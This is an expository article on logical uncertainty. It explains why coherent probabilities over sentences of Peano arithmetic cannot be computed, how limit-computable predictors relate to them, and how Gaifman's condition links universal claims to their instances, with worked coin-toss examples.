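# Probabilities for Undecided Mathematical Statements: Formal Predictors and Gaifman's Condition

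## Being unsure of a mathematical statement

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. For example, a reader can understand every line of a short computer program that prints the digits of π without knowing which digit it prints in the googolth place (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, ask whether that digit is odd. The intuitive probability is one half, although the rules of arithmetic already fix the answer. The reader is unsure because they lack the time to compute the digit, not because they lack a fact about the outside world.

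Researchers in logical uncertainty study what makes a probability, such as one half, a good one for a mathematical statement, and which algorithms could assign good probabilities to every such statement. Logicians, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several. The proposals differ on whether universal claims, those of the form "every number has such-and-such a property", must satisfy Gaifman's condition. This condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, requires the probability of a universal claim to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true.

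Ordinary uncertainty is a different thing, and a box shows the difference. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe one with a single input chute and two output chutes. Inside it a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate contraption, takes a ball from the input chute and drops it into one of the outputs. Someone who does not know which machine sits in the box has ordinary, empirical uncertainty, and opening the lid would help. But a person could hold the complete blueprint, understand every lever, and still be unable to say where the ball comes out, because the machine is too complicated to follow. For that person there is nothing left to look at, and only more thinking will help. An announcement from the institute where Soares and Fallenstein worked, MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes the same predicament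 in terms of software: the reasoner knows the programming language and the program, but not the output. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI.)

Most practical cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster may be unsure what the world is like and also unsure what would follow from its being a certain way.

### Why ordinary probability has no room for the guess

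Standard probability theory handles the unknown machine well and the known but complicated machine not at all. The trouble starts with a rule that looks harmless: if A implies B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B). It is hard to give up, because every way for A to hold is also a way for B to hold:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B) ≥ P(A and B) = P(A).

Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). If φ is true, a long but routine calculation proves it from the rules of arithmetic. Every statement implies a provable one, so "1+1=2" implies φ, and the rule gives P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ). Anyone certain that 1+1=2 must therefore be just as certain of φ, and of every other true claim about a digit. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives P(φ) = 0. The sensible answer, about 1/10, therefore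 breaks the rules whether φ is true or false.

This result assumes logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner is already certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. The assumption also causes problems outside pure mathematics. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and Bloom and Demski point out that nobody can evaluate that probability without knowing what the hypothesis implies.

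In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) considered the proposition that the millionth digit of π is a 7. Good thought it natural, at least for betting, to give this a probability of 1/10 before doing the calculation, but conceded that his own theory, like most others, did not allow it. A laptop can now find the millionth digit in seconds, but the same problem arises for digits that have not been computed. Good considered the problem practical, since applied mathematicians routinely assume that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are close together, and chess players act on lines of play they have not fully worked out.

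He repaired the theory by changing the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, so that it applies only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A set of beliefs that conflicts with an undiscovered theorem then becomes unreasonable only when someone discovers the conflict.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage restated the difficulty in terms of money. Under the theory of personal probability, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must first compute it, even if the computation costs more than the bet could win. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened a reply with this passage and called the problem entirely general. Hacking, and later Daniel Garber, revised the theory to let a reasoner take in logical facts as it discovers them.

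Good's amendment permits a probability of either 1/10 or 9/10 for the unseen digit and gives no guidance for choosing between them. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all repairs that relax the rule until someone proves the implication. Such repairs leave open the original question of which probabilities a reasoner should hold before the proof.

Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies idealised reasoners, took up the problem because an agent reasons under logical uncertainty when it works out the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a highly reliable agent needs to do this in a way that people can trust. The hardest case is an agent that designs a smarter successor, since it can know the successor's program and still be unable to work out everything the successor will do.

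### What could make one in ten correct

The digits of π are fixed, so a claim about a single digit is either true or false, and the probability 1/10 doesn't measure a physical chance. Why is 1/10 a better number than 1/2?

The usual answer is to consider many claims together, such as "the first digit of π is a 7", "the second digit of π is a 7", and so on. About one in ten of the digits computed so far is a 7, so a forecaster who gives each claim probability 1/10 is calibrated, which means that among the claims given a probability near p, a share of about p are true. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a reasoner is not very reliable if the claims it gives a probability of 30% come true 80% of the time, whether those claims concern weather or arithmetic. They also trace back to Savage the related requirement that a reasoner that knows nothing more specific about a claim should give it a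 probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Someone who assigns probability 1/2 to each of the claims "1 is even", "2 is even", "3 is even", ... is perfectly calibrated but misses the obvious pattern that the claims alternate between false and true. A stricter test would also check how often the claims are true within parts of the sequence, such as every second claim. The formal calibration results for logical inductors concern tests of this kind.

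Calibration also depends on which statements count as "similar", and this is much easier to decide for digits than for a famous conjecture. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Yitang Zhang proved the weaker result that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, and Garrabrant and colleagues report that this tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture. Nobody has a long list of comparable conjectures, each with a comparable partial result, from which to calculate a frequency and decide how large the increase should be. Calibration is a standard for probabilities across many statements, so it leaves a lot of freedom in choosing a probability for a statement of this kind.

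### Sentences, theories and models

Saying anything exact about "every mathematical statement" requires fixing a language. In the language of arithmetic, "there is an x such that x + x = 6" is a sentence because it makes a definite claim, while "x + x = 6" is not, because its truth depends on the value of x.

A theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. For example, a very small theory has the single axiom "for every x, x + 0 = x". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. In the small theory, we prove 0 + 0 = 0 by writing down the axiom and substituting 0 for x.

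A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms are true. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form a model of the small theory. So do the hours on a clock face, with 12 in the role of 0 and with 9 + 5 = 2. The sentence "there is an x such that x + 1 = 0" is true on the clock, where 11 + 1 = 0, but false in the ordinary numbers. The small theory can therefore neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would make it true in every model and a refutation would make it false in every model. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem gives the converse, that a sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory.

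Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property that its language can express, which states that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. "PA proves φ" means that there is a proof of φ from these axioms.

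PA can reproduce any computation that finishes. For every program that always halts, some formula describes the program, and PA proves its output for each input. A sentence about the output is easy to write even when the output is hard to find. A few lines are enough to state that the googolth digit of π is odd or, as Soares and Fallenstein note of their box, that the machine drops the ball into the top chute. Researchers therefore treat sentences of arithmetic as a reasonable stand-in for logical questions in general, though Soares and Fallenstein were unsure how much of a realistic agent's reasoning the setting captures.

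The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA. Each has a numeral, a name reached by counting up from zero. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain further objects. We can show this by adding to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and those are all true if c names a large enough ordinary number. So the enlarged theory is consistent, and by the completeness theorem it has a model. In that model, c names an object larger than the value of every numeral.

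### Two senses of "undecided"

A statement can be undecided because nobody has found a proof or refutation, even though one exists. For example, a long enough calculation would in principle determine the googolth digit of π.

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a certain function that governs how the primes are spread, shows the same thing on a grander scale. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues used it as their first example of a conjecture with plenty of evidence and no proof. On 20 November 2026, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with the AI system Claude. It ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. The hypothesis had been decidable from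 Lean's axioms all along, and until that month nobody was in a position to know it. (Lean's axioms are stronger than PA's, so the proof does not by itself show that PA proves the hypothesis. "Undecided" always means undecided from some particular axioms.)

A statement can also be independent of the axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent theory has an independent statement if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

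The best-known example of a sentence that PA leaves undecided comes from Gödel's second theorem. If every possible proof is assigned a number, PA's consistency sentence, Con(PA), states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). It does not refute Con(PA) either, because PA's theorems are true of the ordinary numbers, and a refutation would therefore mean that a proof of 0 = 1 existed. Adding Con(PA) as a new axiom does not remove the problem, since the larger theory cannot prove its own consistency sentence.

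For each number n, PA proves by direct calculation that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but PA does not prove Con(PA), the claim that this holds for every n. By the completeness theorem, PA therefore has a model in which Con(PA) is false. This model must be nonstandard. It contains an object, greater than every numeral, that meets the formal definition of "codes a proof of 0 = 1" but corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. A reasoner who has checked a trillion instances, or in some idealised sense all of them, can still ask whether to be certain of Con(PA).

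Nobody can say in advance which sense applies to an open conjecture. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, still listed the full conjecture as open in October 2026. The conjecture may have an undiscovered proof or refutation in PA, or it may be independent. No algorithm can sort all sentences into those that PA settles and those that it does not, so a predictor has to use the same method to give probabilities to both kinds.

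### How far a computation can go

Logicians classify sentences by the "for all" and "there is" phrases at the front. In the four simplest forms, a machine can check the rest of the sentence for any given numbers.

| Form | Shape | Example | What checking cases can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π1 | for all x | No number x codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA | One counterexample refutes it |
| Σ1 | there is an x | A given program halts after some number x of steps | One witness proves it |
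| Π2 | for all x there is a y | From every start x, the Collatz procedure reaches 1 after some number y of steps | Neither proves nor refutes it |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that for all y | π has a last 7: some place x such that no later place y holds a 7 | Neither proves nor refutes it |

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because it can verify the witness. A Π1 sentence independent of PA must therefore be true of the standard natural numbers. If it were false, it would have a counterexample, and PA would refute it. Independence from PA does not settle whether a Π2 sentence is true.

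Questions, too, differ in how much they ask of an algorithm. A question is computable if one program always stops with the right answer, as with the nth digit of π. Whether program number n ever halts is not computable, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, but it is limit-computable. Begin with the answer "no", run program n, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once, so it always settles on the truth. The catch is that a "no" which has stood for a million years may still be about to change, and nothing computable bounds the wait. In symbols, f is limit-computable if there is a computable g with

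f(n) = lim g(n, t) as t → ∞.

Some harder questions can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, but no computable method of revising guesses converges to the right answer in every case. One example is whether program n halts on every input, which means that for every input x there is a number y such that the program halts on x within y steps. The question of which sentences of arithmetic are true is harder still, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines the answer.

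A logical predictor is an algorithm that outputs probabilities for sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. If its probabilities for a sentence converge, the limit is limit-computable by definition, but it may never be possible to say how close the current probability is to that limit. Garrabrant and colleagues list computability first among the properties a good method should have. They admit that this requirement may seem too obvious to mention, but it excludes some otherwise attractive ways of assigning probabilities.

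## Coherent probabilities over sentences and why they cannot be computed

No program can compute probabilities that meet the most natural standard, coherence, which Gaifman formulated for sentences of logic in 1964. Coherent probabilities follow the ordinary rules of probability, with "provable from PA" in place of "certain".

Let P be a function that gives each sentence of arithmetic a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent relative to PA if it meets two conditions:

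1. If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The familiar rules follow in a line or two each. A sentence and its negation are never both true, so the second condition gives P(φ or not-φ) = P(φ) + P(not-φ). PA proves "φ or not-φ", so the left side is 1, and therefore

P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ).

In particular, a sentence that PA refutes has probability 0. The rule about implication also follows, because if PA proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) ≤ 1 and therefore P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). If PA also proves that ψ implies φ, the two probabilities are equal.

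*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts from a different but equivalent list of axioms. One is a splitting rule, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ). It follows from the second condition because "φ and ψ" and "φ and not-ψ" cannot both be true, and φ is true exactly when one of them is.

Coherence therefore implies logical omniscience, so a coherent P assigns probability 1 or 0 to every claim about a digit of π. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a coherent P as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever, after proving everything provable and refuting everything refutable. Such a reasoner can still be unsure of independent sentences, and coherence constrains their probabilities very little. For example, P(Con(PA)) could be 0.99 or 0.01.

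### A distribution over complete theories

A reasoner who has already proved everything provable can still be unsure, roughly, about which complete theory of arithmetic is the right one. A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. PA is not complete, but for every model of PA, the set of all sentences true in that model is a complete and consistent theory that extends PA. The ordinary numbers give one such theory, and a nonstandard model in which Con(PA) is false gives another.

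By Gaifman's representation theorem, P is coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions of PA such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the probability of the set of extensions containing φ.

Suppose, for example, that a language has only two basic sentences, A and B, and the axioms settle nothing about either of them. Then there are four complete theories, and we can give them any weights that add up to 1.

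| Theory | A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | true | true | 0.4 |
| T2 | true | false | 0.3 |
| T3 | false | true | 0.2 |
| T4 | false | false | 0.1 |

Adding up rows gives every other probability. P(A) is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, P(B) is 0.6, and P(A or B) is 0.9. The sentence "A implies B" fails only in T2, so its probability is 0.7. We can also recover the weights from the probabilities, since the weight of T2 is P(A and not-B). If someone instead assigns P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.2, the first three rows have weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. These add up to 1.1, so T4 would need a weight of −0.1, which makes the assigned probabilities incoherent.

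To update on B, we delete T2 and T4 and rescale the remaining probabilities, which changes the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. In Yuan's example for arithmetic, a reasoner who starts with PA and comes to believe Con(PA) discards the models in which PA is inconsistent. But a reasoner who computes another digit of π has no models to discard, because the digits are the same in every extension of PA. Ordinary updating therefore cannot represent the effect of simply thinking for longer.

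Logical relations between arithmetic sentences can rule out rows. Let A be Con(PA), and let B be Con(PA + Con(PA)). PA proves that B implies A, since any contradiction derivable from PA is also derivable from PA + Con(PA). T3 is therefore impossible, and its weight must go to the other three rows. Each of these splits repeatedly as we add sentences.

This endless splitting complicates one direction of the theorem's proof. The other direction is easy. If we start from a distribution over theories, every theory contains all the theorems of PA, and no theory contains two incompatible sentences, so both conditions hold. In the harder direction we start from P, and there are too many complete theories for each to have a positive weight, so the weights have to go to sets of theories. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give the set of theories containing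 φ the weight P(φ), and then check that the weights add up correctly over infinite sequences of disjoint sets.

The weights might not extend to a full probability distribution if the sets could shrink to nothing while their weights stayed above, say, 0.1. Suppose that no complete consistent theory contains all of φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on. Then these sentences together contradict PA. A proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of them, so PA refutes the conjunction of those sentences, which therefore has probability 0. The weights thus reach 0 after finitely many steps, and by a standard theorem of measure theory they extend to a full probability distribution.

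### Why no program computes one

Probabilities can be irrational, so computing one means approximating it to any desired precision. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual definition. A real number r is computable if a single program, given any n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of r. For example, π is computable because a program can print as many of its digits as we need, and once it has printed 3.1415, we know that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416. Likewise, P is computable if a single program, given any sentence φ and any n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ).

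No coherent P over PA is computable, even in this sense. Mercier and colleagues prove this by showing that a computable P would yield a computable, complete and consistent extension of PA, which cannot exist.

Suppose P is coherent and computable. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on. We build a theory by accepting either φn or its negation at each stage n, and we keep the conjunction c of everything accepted so far at a positive probability. At the start c is "0 = 0", which has probability 1. At stage n the splitting rule gives

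P(c) = P(c and φn) + P(c and not-φn).

The left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. We approximate both terms by fractions with smaller and smaller error bounds until one fraction exceeds its error bound. The term it approximates must then be positive, so we accept the corresponding sentence and go on to stage n + 1.

A program generally cannot confirm that a number is exactly 0, since a later digit might not be 0. The search only needs to recognise a positive number, and there is always one to find. It does not have to pick the likelier side. With the weights in the table, it might accept not-A, which has probability 0.3, and continue. The probability of c may approach 0 over the stages as long as it never reaches 0.

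The accepted sentences form a complete theory, because the procedure decides every sentence. The theory is consistent, because a contradiction would follow from finitely many accepted sentences, and their conjunction would have probability 0, which the test rules out. It contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and so fails the test. A program therefore decides which sentences belong to a complete consistent extension of PA. The theory can then serve as its own list of axioms, so by Rosser's theorem some sentence is independent of it. This contradicts its completeness, so the supposition was false.

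*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, gives a shorter proof. If P were computable, a program could estimate P(φ) for any sentence φ with an error of less than a quarter, then print "yes" if the estimate is above one half and "no" otherwise. It would print "yes" for every provable sentence, since P gives these probability 1, and "no" for every refutable one, since P gives these probability 0. This is impossible, because Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "the program prints 'no' when given S". If the program prints "no", PA can verify the run and so proves S, and the output should have been "yes". If it prints "yes", PA refutes S, and the output should have been "no".

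Mercier and colleagues also rule out a program that produces lower bounds converging to the probability of every sentence, or one that does the same with upper bounds. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not-φ), subtracting rising lower bounds on P(not-φ) from 1 gives falling upper bounds on P(φ). A program with converging lower bounds for every sentence would therefore have converging upper bounds too. It could then compute P(φ) to any accuracy by waiting until the two bounds were close enough, but P is not computable.

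The obstacle comes from the strength of PA. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide every sentence in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. The only coherent assignment there gives true sentences probability 1 and false sentences probability 0, and it is computable. A function over the sentences of PA can also be computable if it disregards logic, for example by giving every sentence probability one half. Mercier and colleagues object that such a function defeats the purpose of using a logical language, because it doesn't reflect which sentences follow from which.

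### What an impossible norm is worth

Philosophers disagree about whether a standard that no real reasoner can meet applies to real reasoners. Jennifer Carr defended ideal epistemology, the study of what an unlimited reasoner would believe. Carr argued in part that there is no principled way to decide which human limitations lower the standard for rationality (poor memory, perhaps) and which do not (delusional reasoning). David Thorstad defended bounded rationality in reply, the view that what is rational for an agent depends on its abilities and on the time and effort needed to use them.

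Lopez-Wild's "computable Bayesian epistemology" falls between the two. It restricts an agent to what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do, but sets no limit on the machine's time or memory. Lopez-Wild applies this same standard to every agent, including the reader, a computer and a dog. If no Turing machine can satisfy a norm, real agents are not obliged to satisfy it.

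The paper's own application concerns infinite sums. Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win. Such a lottery is only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of two exclusive outcomes add up properly but those of infinitely many do not. Lopez-Wild proves that no merely finitely additive measure is computable. Roughly, a machine that receives the members of a set one by one must give an estimate after receiving finitely many. At that point it cannot distinguish a finite set, which has probability 0, from the set of all natural numbers, which has probability 1.

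The argument depends on presenting sets to the machine as unending lists. Sentences are finite strings, and a coherent assignment over them always extends to a countably additive distribution over theories, so this theorem does not count against coherence over PA. The problem for coherence comes from applying Lopez-Wild's principle to the result about PA. Lopez-Wild assumes that bounded agents should have coherent beliefs, and for many everyday probability models they can. Over arithmetic no computable agent can, so by the same principle computable agents are not obliged to, and a weaker norm has to replace coherence.

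### Reaching a coherent assignment in the limit

Mercier and colleagues sought probabilities that meet two demands made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities accessible enough for a "learning machine" to use. Computable probabilities are unavailable, so the next option is limit-computable ones, which do exist.

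The construction completes PA one sentence at a time. It goes through the list φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on, accepting each sentence unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Each step preserves consistency, and every sentence is eventually decided. Solomon Feferman observed in 1960 that PA can define a completion of itself in this way, although it cannot prove that the set it defines is a completion.

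No program can carry out the steps directly, because no program can decide in general whether a refutation exists. But a program can provisionally accept every sentence while it searches for refutations. When it finds one for φn, it switches to not-φn and redoes its decisions on all later sentences in the list. The decision on φ1 changes at most once. Once that decision has settled, the decision on φ2 can change at most once more, and so on down the list. The first ten decisions together change at most 1,023 times. Every decision therefore settles eventually, though no computable function bounds how long that takes.

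One cannot do better than this with complete theories. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can list either the members or the non-members of a complete consistent extension of PA. If a program could list the members, we could decide any φ by waiting for φ or not-φ to appear, so the theory would be computable. If a program could list the non-members, we could list the members too, by adding φ whenever not-φ appeared.

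Giving probability 1 to the sentences in the completed theory and 0 to the rest yields a coherent, limit-computable P. It is not an appealing one. It has no uncertainty whatever, so conditioning on new information never changes it. Its opinions also depend on the order of the list. If "not Con(PA)" happens to come first, the procedure accepts it, since PA does not refute it, and P is certain forever that PA is inconsistent. Both axioms of coherence permit this. (Gaifman's condition would not.)

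Mixtures bring back some uncertainty. Run the construction twice, once starting from PA plus Con(PA) and once from PA plus its negation, and call the resulting assignments P1 and P2. Then

P(φ) = 0.9 × P1(φ) + 0.1 × P2(φ)

is coherent and gives Con(PA) probability 0.9. It is limit-computable, because we can revise each half separately and average the current guesses. Mercier and colleagues mix any finite number of completions in this manner. Theirs start from different combinations of basic empirical claims, which they add to the language of arithmetic, and the resulting probabilities do respond to evidence. There are infinitely many such mixtures. Each of them is still dogmatic somewhere, since a sentence missing from all of its finitely many theories gets probability 0 even if PA never refutes it. Abram Demski's 2012 prior avoids this by drawing on infinitely many theories.

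Mercier and colleagues see little value in their own positive result, because there is no bound on how far the current output is from the limit and no way to tell whether the limit lies above or below it. They argue that sensible scientists rely on statistical methods that are guaranteed to work only as the sample grows without end when they also know that convergence is reasonably fast, and here there is no such knowledge. Conditional probabilities have the same problem, since each is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers and so is also limit-computable without an error bound. They conclude that, for finite beings, a probability available only in the limit is as useless as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic.

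This seems right if the aim is to find the value of P, but it is less clear that this should be the aim. An estimate of 1/10 for the probability that a remote digit of π is a 7 is sensible, but evidently not because it is close to the limiting probability. That limit is 0 or 1, so the estimate is off by either 1/10 or 9/10.

### From a coherent assignment to a predictor

The thing to specify, then, is the procedure and not only the assignment that it approaches. This is a logical predictor, and *Inductive Coherence* defines one under the name "approximation scheme". It is a program M that takes a number n and a sentence φ and outputs a fraction Mₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. We can think of n as the time M has had to think. M approximates P if, for every sentence φ,

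lim Mₙ(φ) = P(φ) as n → ∞.

A reasonable first demand is that the limit P be coherent. This rules out, for example, a predictor that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and probability 1 from then on. *Logical Induction* mentions this predictor as an easy way to be right, in the limit, about which sentences are provable. But the predictor gives both Con(PA) and its negation probability 0 forever, and in a coherent limit the two probabilities would have to add up to 1.

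However, coherence in the limit does not constrain a predictor's values at any particular time. Any predictor M with a coherent limit can be modified to output arbitrary values for a sentence of k symbols until n reaches 2 to the power 2ᵏ, and to copy M after that. Each sentence gets arbitrary values for only finitely many steps, so the limit is unchanged. But for a sentence of ten symbols, those values last for 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with over 300 digits. At any given time, the modified predictor's values are arbitrary for all but finitely many sentences. Replacing 2 to the power 2ᵏ with a faster-growing computable function makes the delay as long as one likes.

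Garrabrant and colleagues describe the same failure with a program called prg, which outputs a single number for each input. The claims "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" cannot both be true, but a predictor with a coherent limit may give both of them probability 1 until it has run prg on the input 7. It then corrects the probabilities, but the prediction is no longer needed because the output is already known.

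It helps only a little to require Mₙ to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length at most n, as Demski does. *Inductive Coherence* points out that the predictor may still output arbitrary values for a claim about a computation until it finds the proof, which may be as long as the computation. A person who knows that prg outputs only one number can see that the two claims exclude each other, and will keep the sum of their probabilities at or below 1 without running prg. To get the same behavior from a predictor, one has to impose some weakened form of coherence on the values Mₙ(φ) before it finds the proofs.

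## Gaifman's condition defined

Coherence puts a ceiling on the probability of a universal claim but no floor under it. The claim "for all x, φ(x)" implies each of its instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, so a coherent P cannot give the claim a higher probability than it gives any finite collection of instances taken together. It can, however, give the claim a much lower one. Gaifman's condition rules this out by requiring, for every formula φ with one free variable x, that

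P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)) as n → ∞.

Let U be a universal claim and Cₙ the conjunction of its first n instances. For every coherent P, P(Cₙ) converges to a limit L as n grows, because adding an instance to a conjunction never raises its probability and probabilities are never below 0. Coherence implies that P(U) ≤ L, and Gaifman's condition is that P(U) = L.

There is a matching form for existential claims:

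P(there is an x such that φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) or φ(1) or ... or φ(n)) as n → ∞.

For a coherent P, either form implies the other. "There is an x such that φ(x)" is the negation of "for all x, not-φ(x)", so its probability is 1 minus the limit of P(not-φ(0) and ... and not-φ(n)). For each n, 1 minus the probability of this conjunction is the probability that at least one of φ(0), ..., φ(n) is true.

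Gaifman published the condition in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), and Scott and Krauss named it after him in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966). Gaifman and Snir, in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), trace it to an abstract Gaifman contributed to a congress in 1960. They write the existential form with a supremum, the smallest number that no finite disjunction of instances exceeds in probability. For the natural numbers this equals the limit, but the supremum is also defined when there are too many objects to list.

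In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) extended the condition to higher-order logic, where "for all" can range over functions as well as numbers. In their version, the probability that two functions r and s are the same must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that they agree on the first n arguments the language can name. The number 8 can also be named 3 + 5 or 2 × 4, but one name for each number is enough.

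### From finite patterns to quantified sentences

Gaifman and Snir wanted to study learning from experience, so they added symbols for empirical facts to the language of arithmetic. For example, H(x) could mean that the xth toss of a coin comes up heads. Suppose P treats the tosses as fair and independent. This fixes the probability of any finite pattern, such as 1/8 for three heads in a row, but doesn't obviously fix the probability that heads comes up infinitely often. In symbols, that sentence is "for every x there is a y > x such that H(y)", and we can find its probability by using the condition twice.

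First we apply the condition to "for every x". The probability that heads comes up infinitely often is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that there is a head after toss 0, a head after toss 1, and so on up to a head after toss n. A head after toss n makes all of these true. Next we use the existential form. The probability of a head somewhere in tosses n + 1 to m is 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻ⁿ⁾, which tends to 1 as m grows, so there is a head after toss n with probability 1. This is true for every n, so heads comes up infinitely often with probability 1.

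The same method works for any number of quantifiers. Gaifman and Snir prove that if two assignments satisfy the condition and agree on all sentences without quantifiers, they agree on every sentence.

Coherence alone does not guarantee this. If a coin is fair for its first n tosses and lands tails ever after, the probability of infinitely many heads is 0, whatever n is. By taking a limit of these assignments as n grows, we get a coherent P that matches a fair coin on every finite run but still gives "heads comes up infinitely often" probability 0.

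### Learning a universal claim from its instances

Now suppose that a reasoner starts with some positive probability for U and updates on the first n instances. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(U given Cₙ) = P(U and Cₙ) / P(Cₙ) = P(U) / P(Cₙ).

The second step holds because U implies Cₙ, so "U and Cₙ" is equivalent to U. The numerator stays fixed while the denominator falls towards L, so the reasoner's belief in U rises towards P(U)/L. This limit equals 1 exactly when P(U) = L, which is Gaifman's condition for φ.

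In Hutter and colleagues' statement of this result, belief in U tends to 1 if and only if the condition holds for φ and P(U) is positive. The condition alone is not enough because it can hold when P(U) is 0. For example, a reasoner who is certain that a coin is fair satisfies it for "every toss comes up heads", since P(U) and L are both 0, but no run of heads will raise its belief in that claim above 0.

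For a case where learning succeeds, suppose the reasoner gives probability 0.2 to a coin with two heads and 0.8 to a fair coin. U is the claim that every toss comes up heads. A fair coin produces n heads in a row with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

P(U given Cₙ) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2⁻ⁿ).

After ten heads this is 0.2/0.20078, or about 0.996. P(Cₙ) tends to 0.2, which is P(U), so the condition holds and belief in U tends to 1.

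Now let the reasoner give 0.2 to the coin with two heads, 0.7 to the fair coin, and the remaining 0.1 to a stranger possibility. In this third world, toss 0, toss 1, toss 2 and every other numbered toss come up heads, but the sentence "every toss comes up heads" is false. Then

P(U given Cₙ) = 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2⁻ⁿ),

which never passes 2/3.

| Heads seen | Belief in U, without the third world | Belief in U, with the third world | Belief that the next toss is heads, with the third world |
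|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.889 | 0.621 | 0.966 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.665 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.999996 | 0.66667 | 0.999999 |

The run of heads soon rules out the fair coin for practical purposes, but it cannot separate the other two worlds, since both predict heads every time. The odds between them stay at the initial two to one.

The last column shows that the third world does not make the reasoner's predictions worse. After ten heads, the reasoner doubts the universal claim but gives a probability of more than 0.997 to the next million tosses all coming up heads.

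### The world where every numbered instance holds

The third world is consistent because it has a model. "For all x, H(x)" is false in a model if H fails for at least one object there. Since H holds of every object that has a numeral, it must fail for some object c that has none and is larger than every numeral. The model is therefore nonstandard.

Arithmetic has real examples, which don't depend on a cth coin toss that never happens. The simplest is PA's consistency sentence, Con(PA). PA proves every instance of it, so every coherent P gives each finite conjunction of instances probability 1. Therefore L = 1, and Gaifman's condition requires P(Con(PA)) = 1.

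Coherence alone allows any probability for Con(PA), since we can mix a complete theory containing Con(PA) with one containing its negation in any proportion. The second theory has only nonstandard models and corresponds to the third world.

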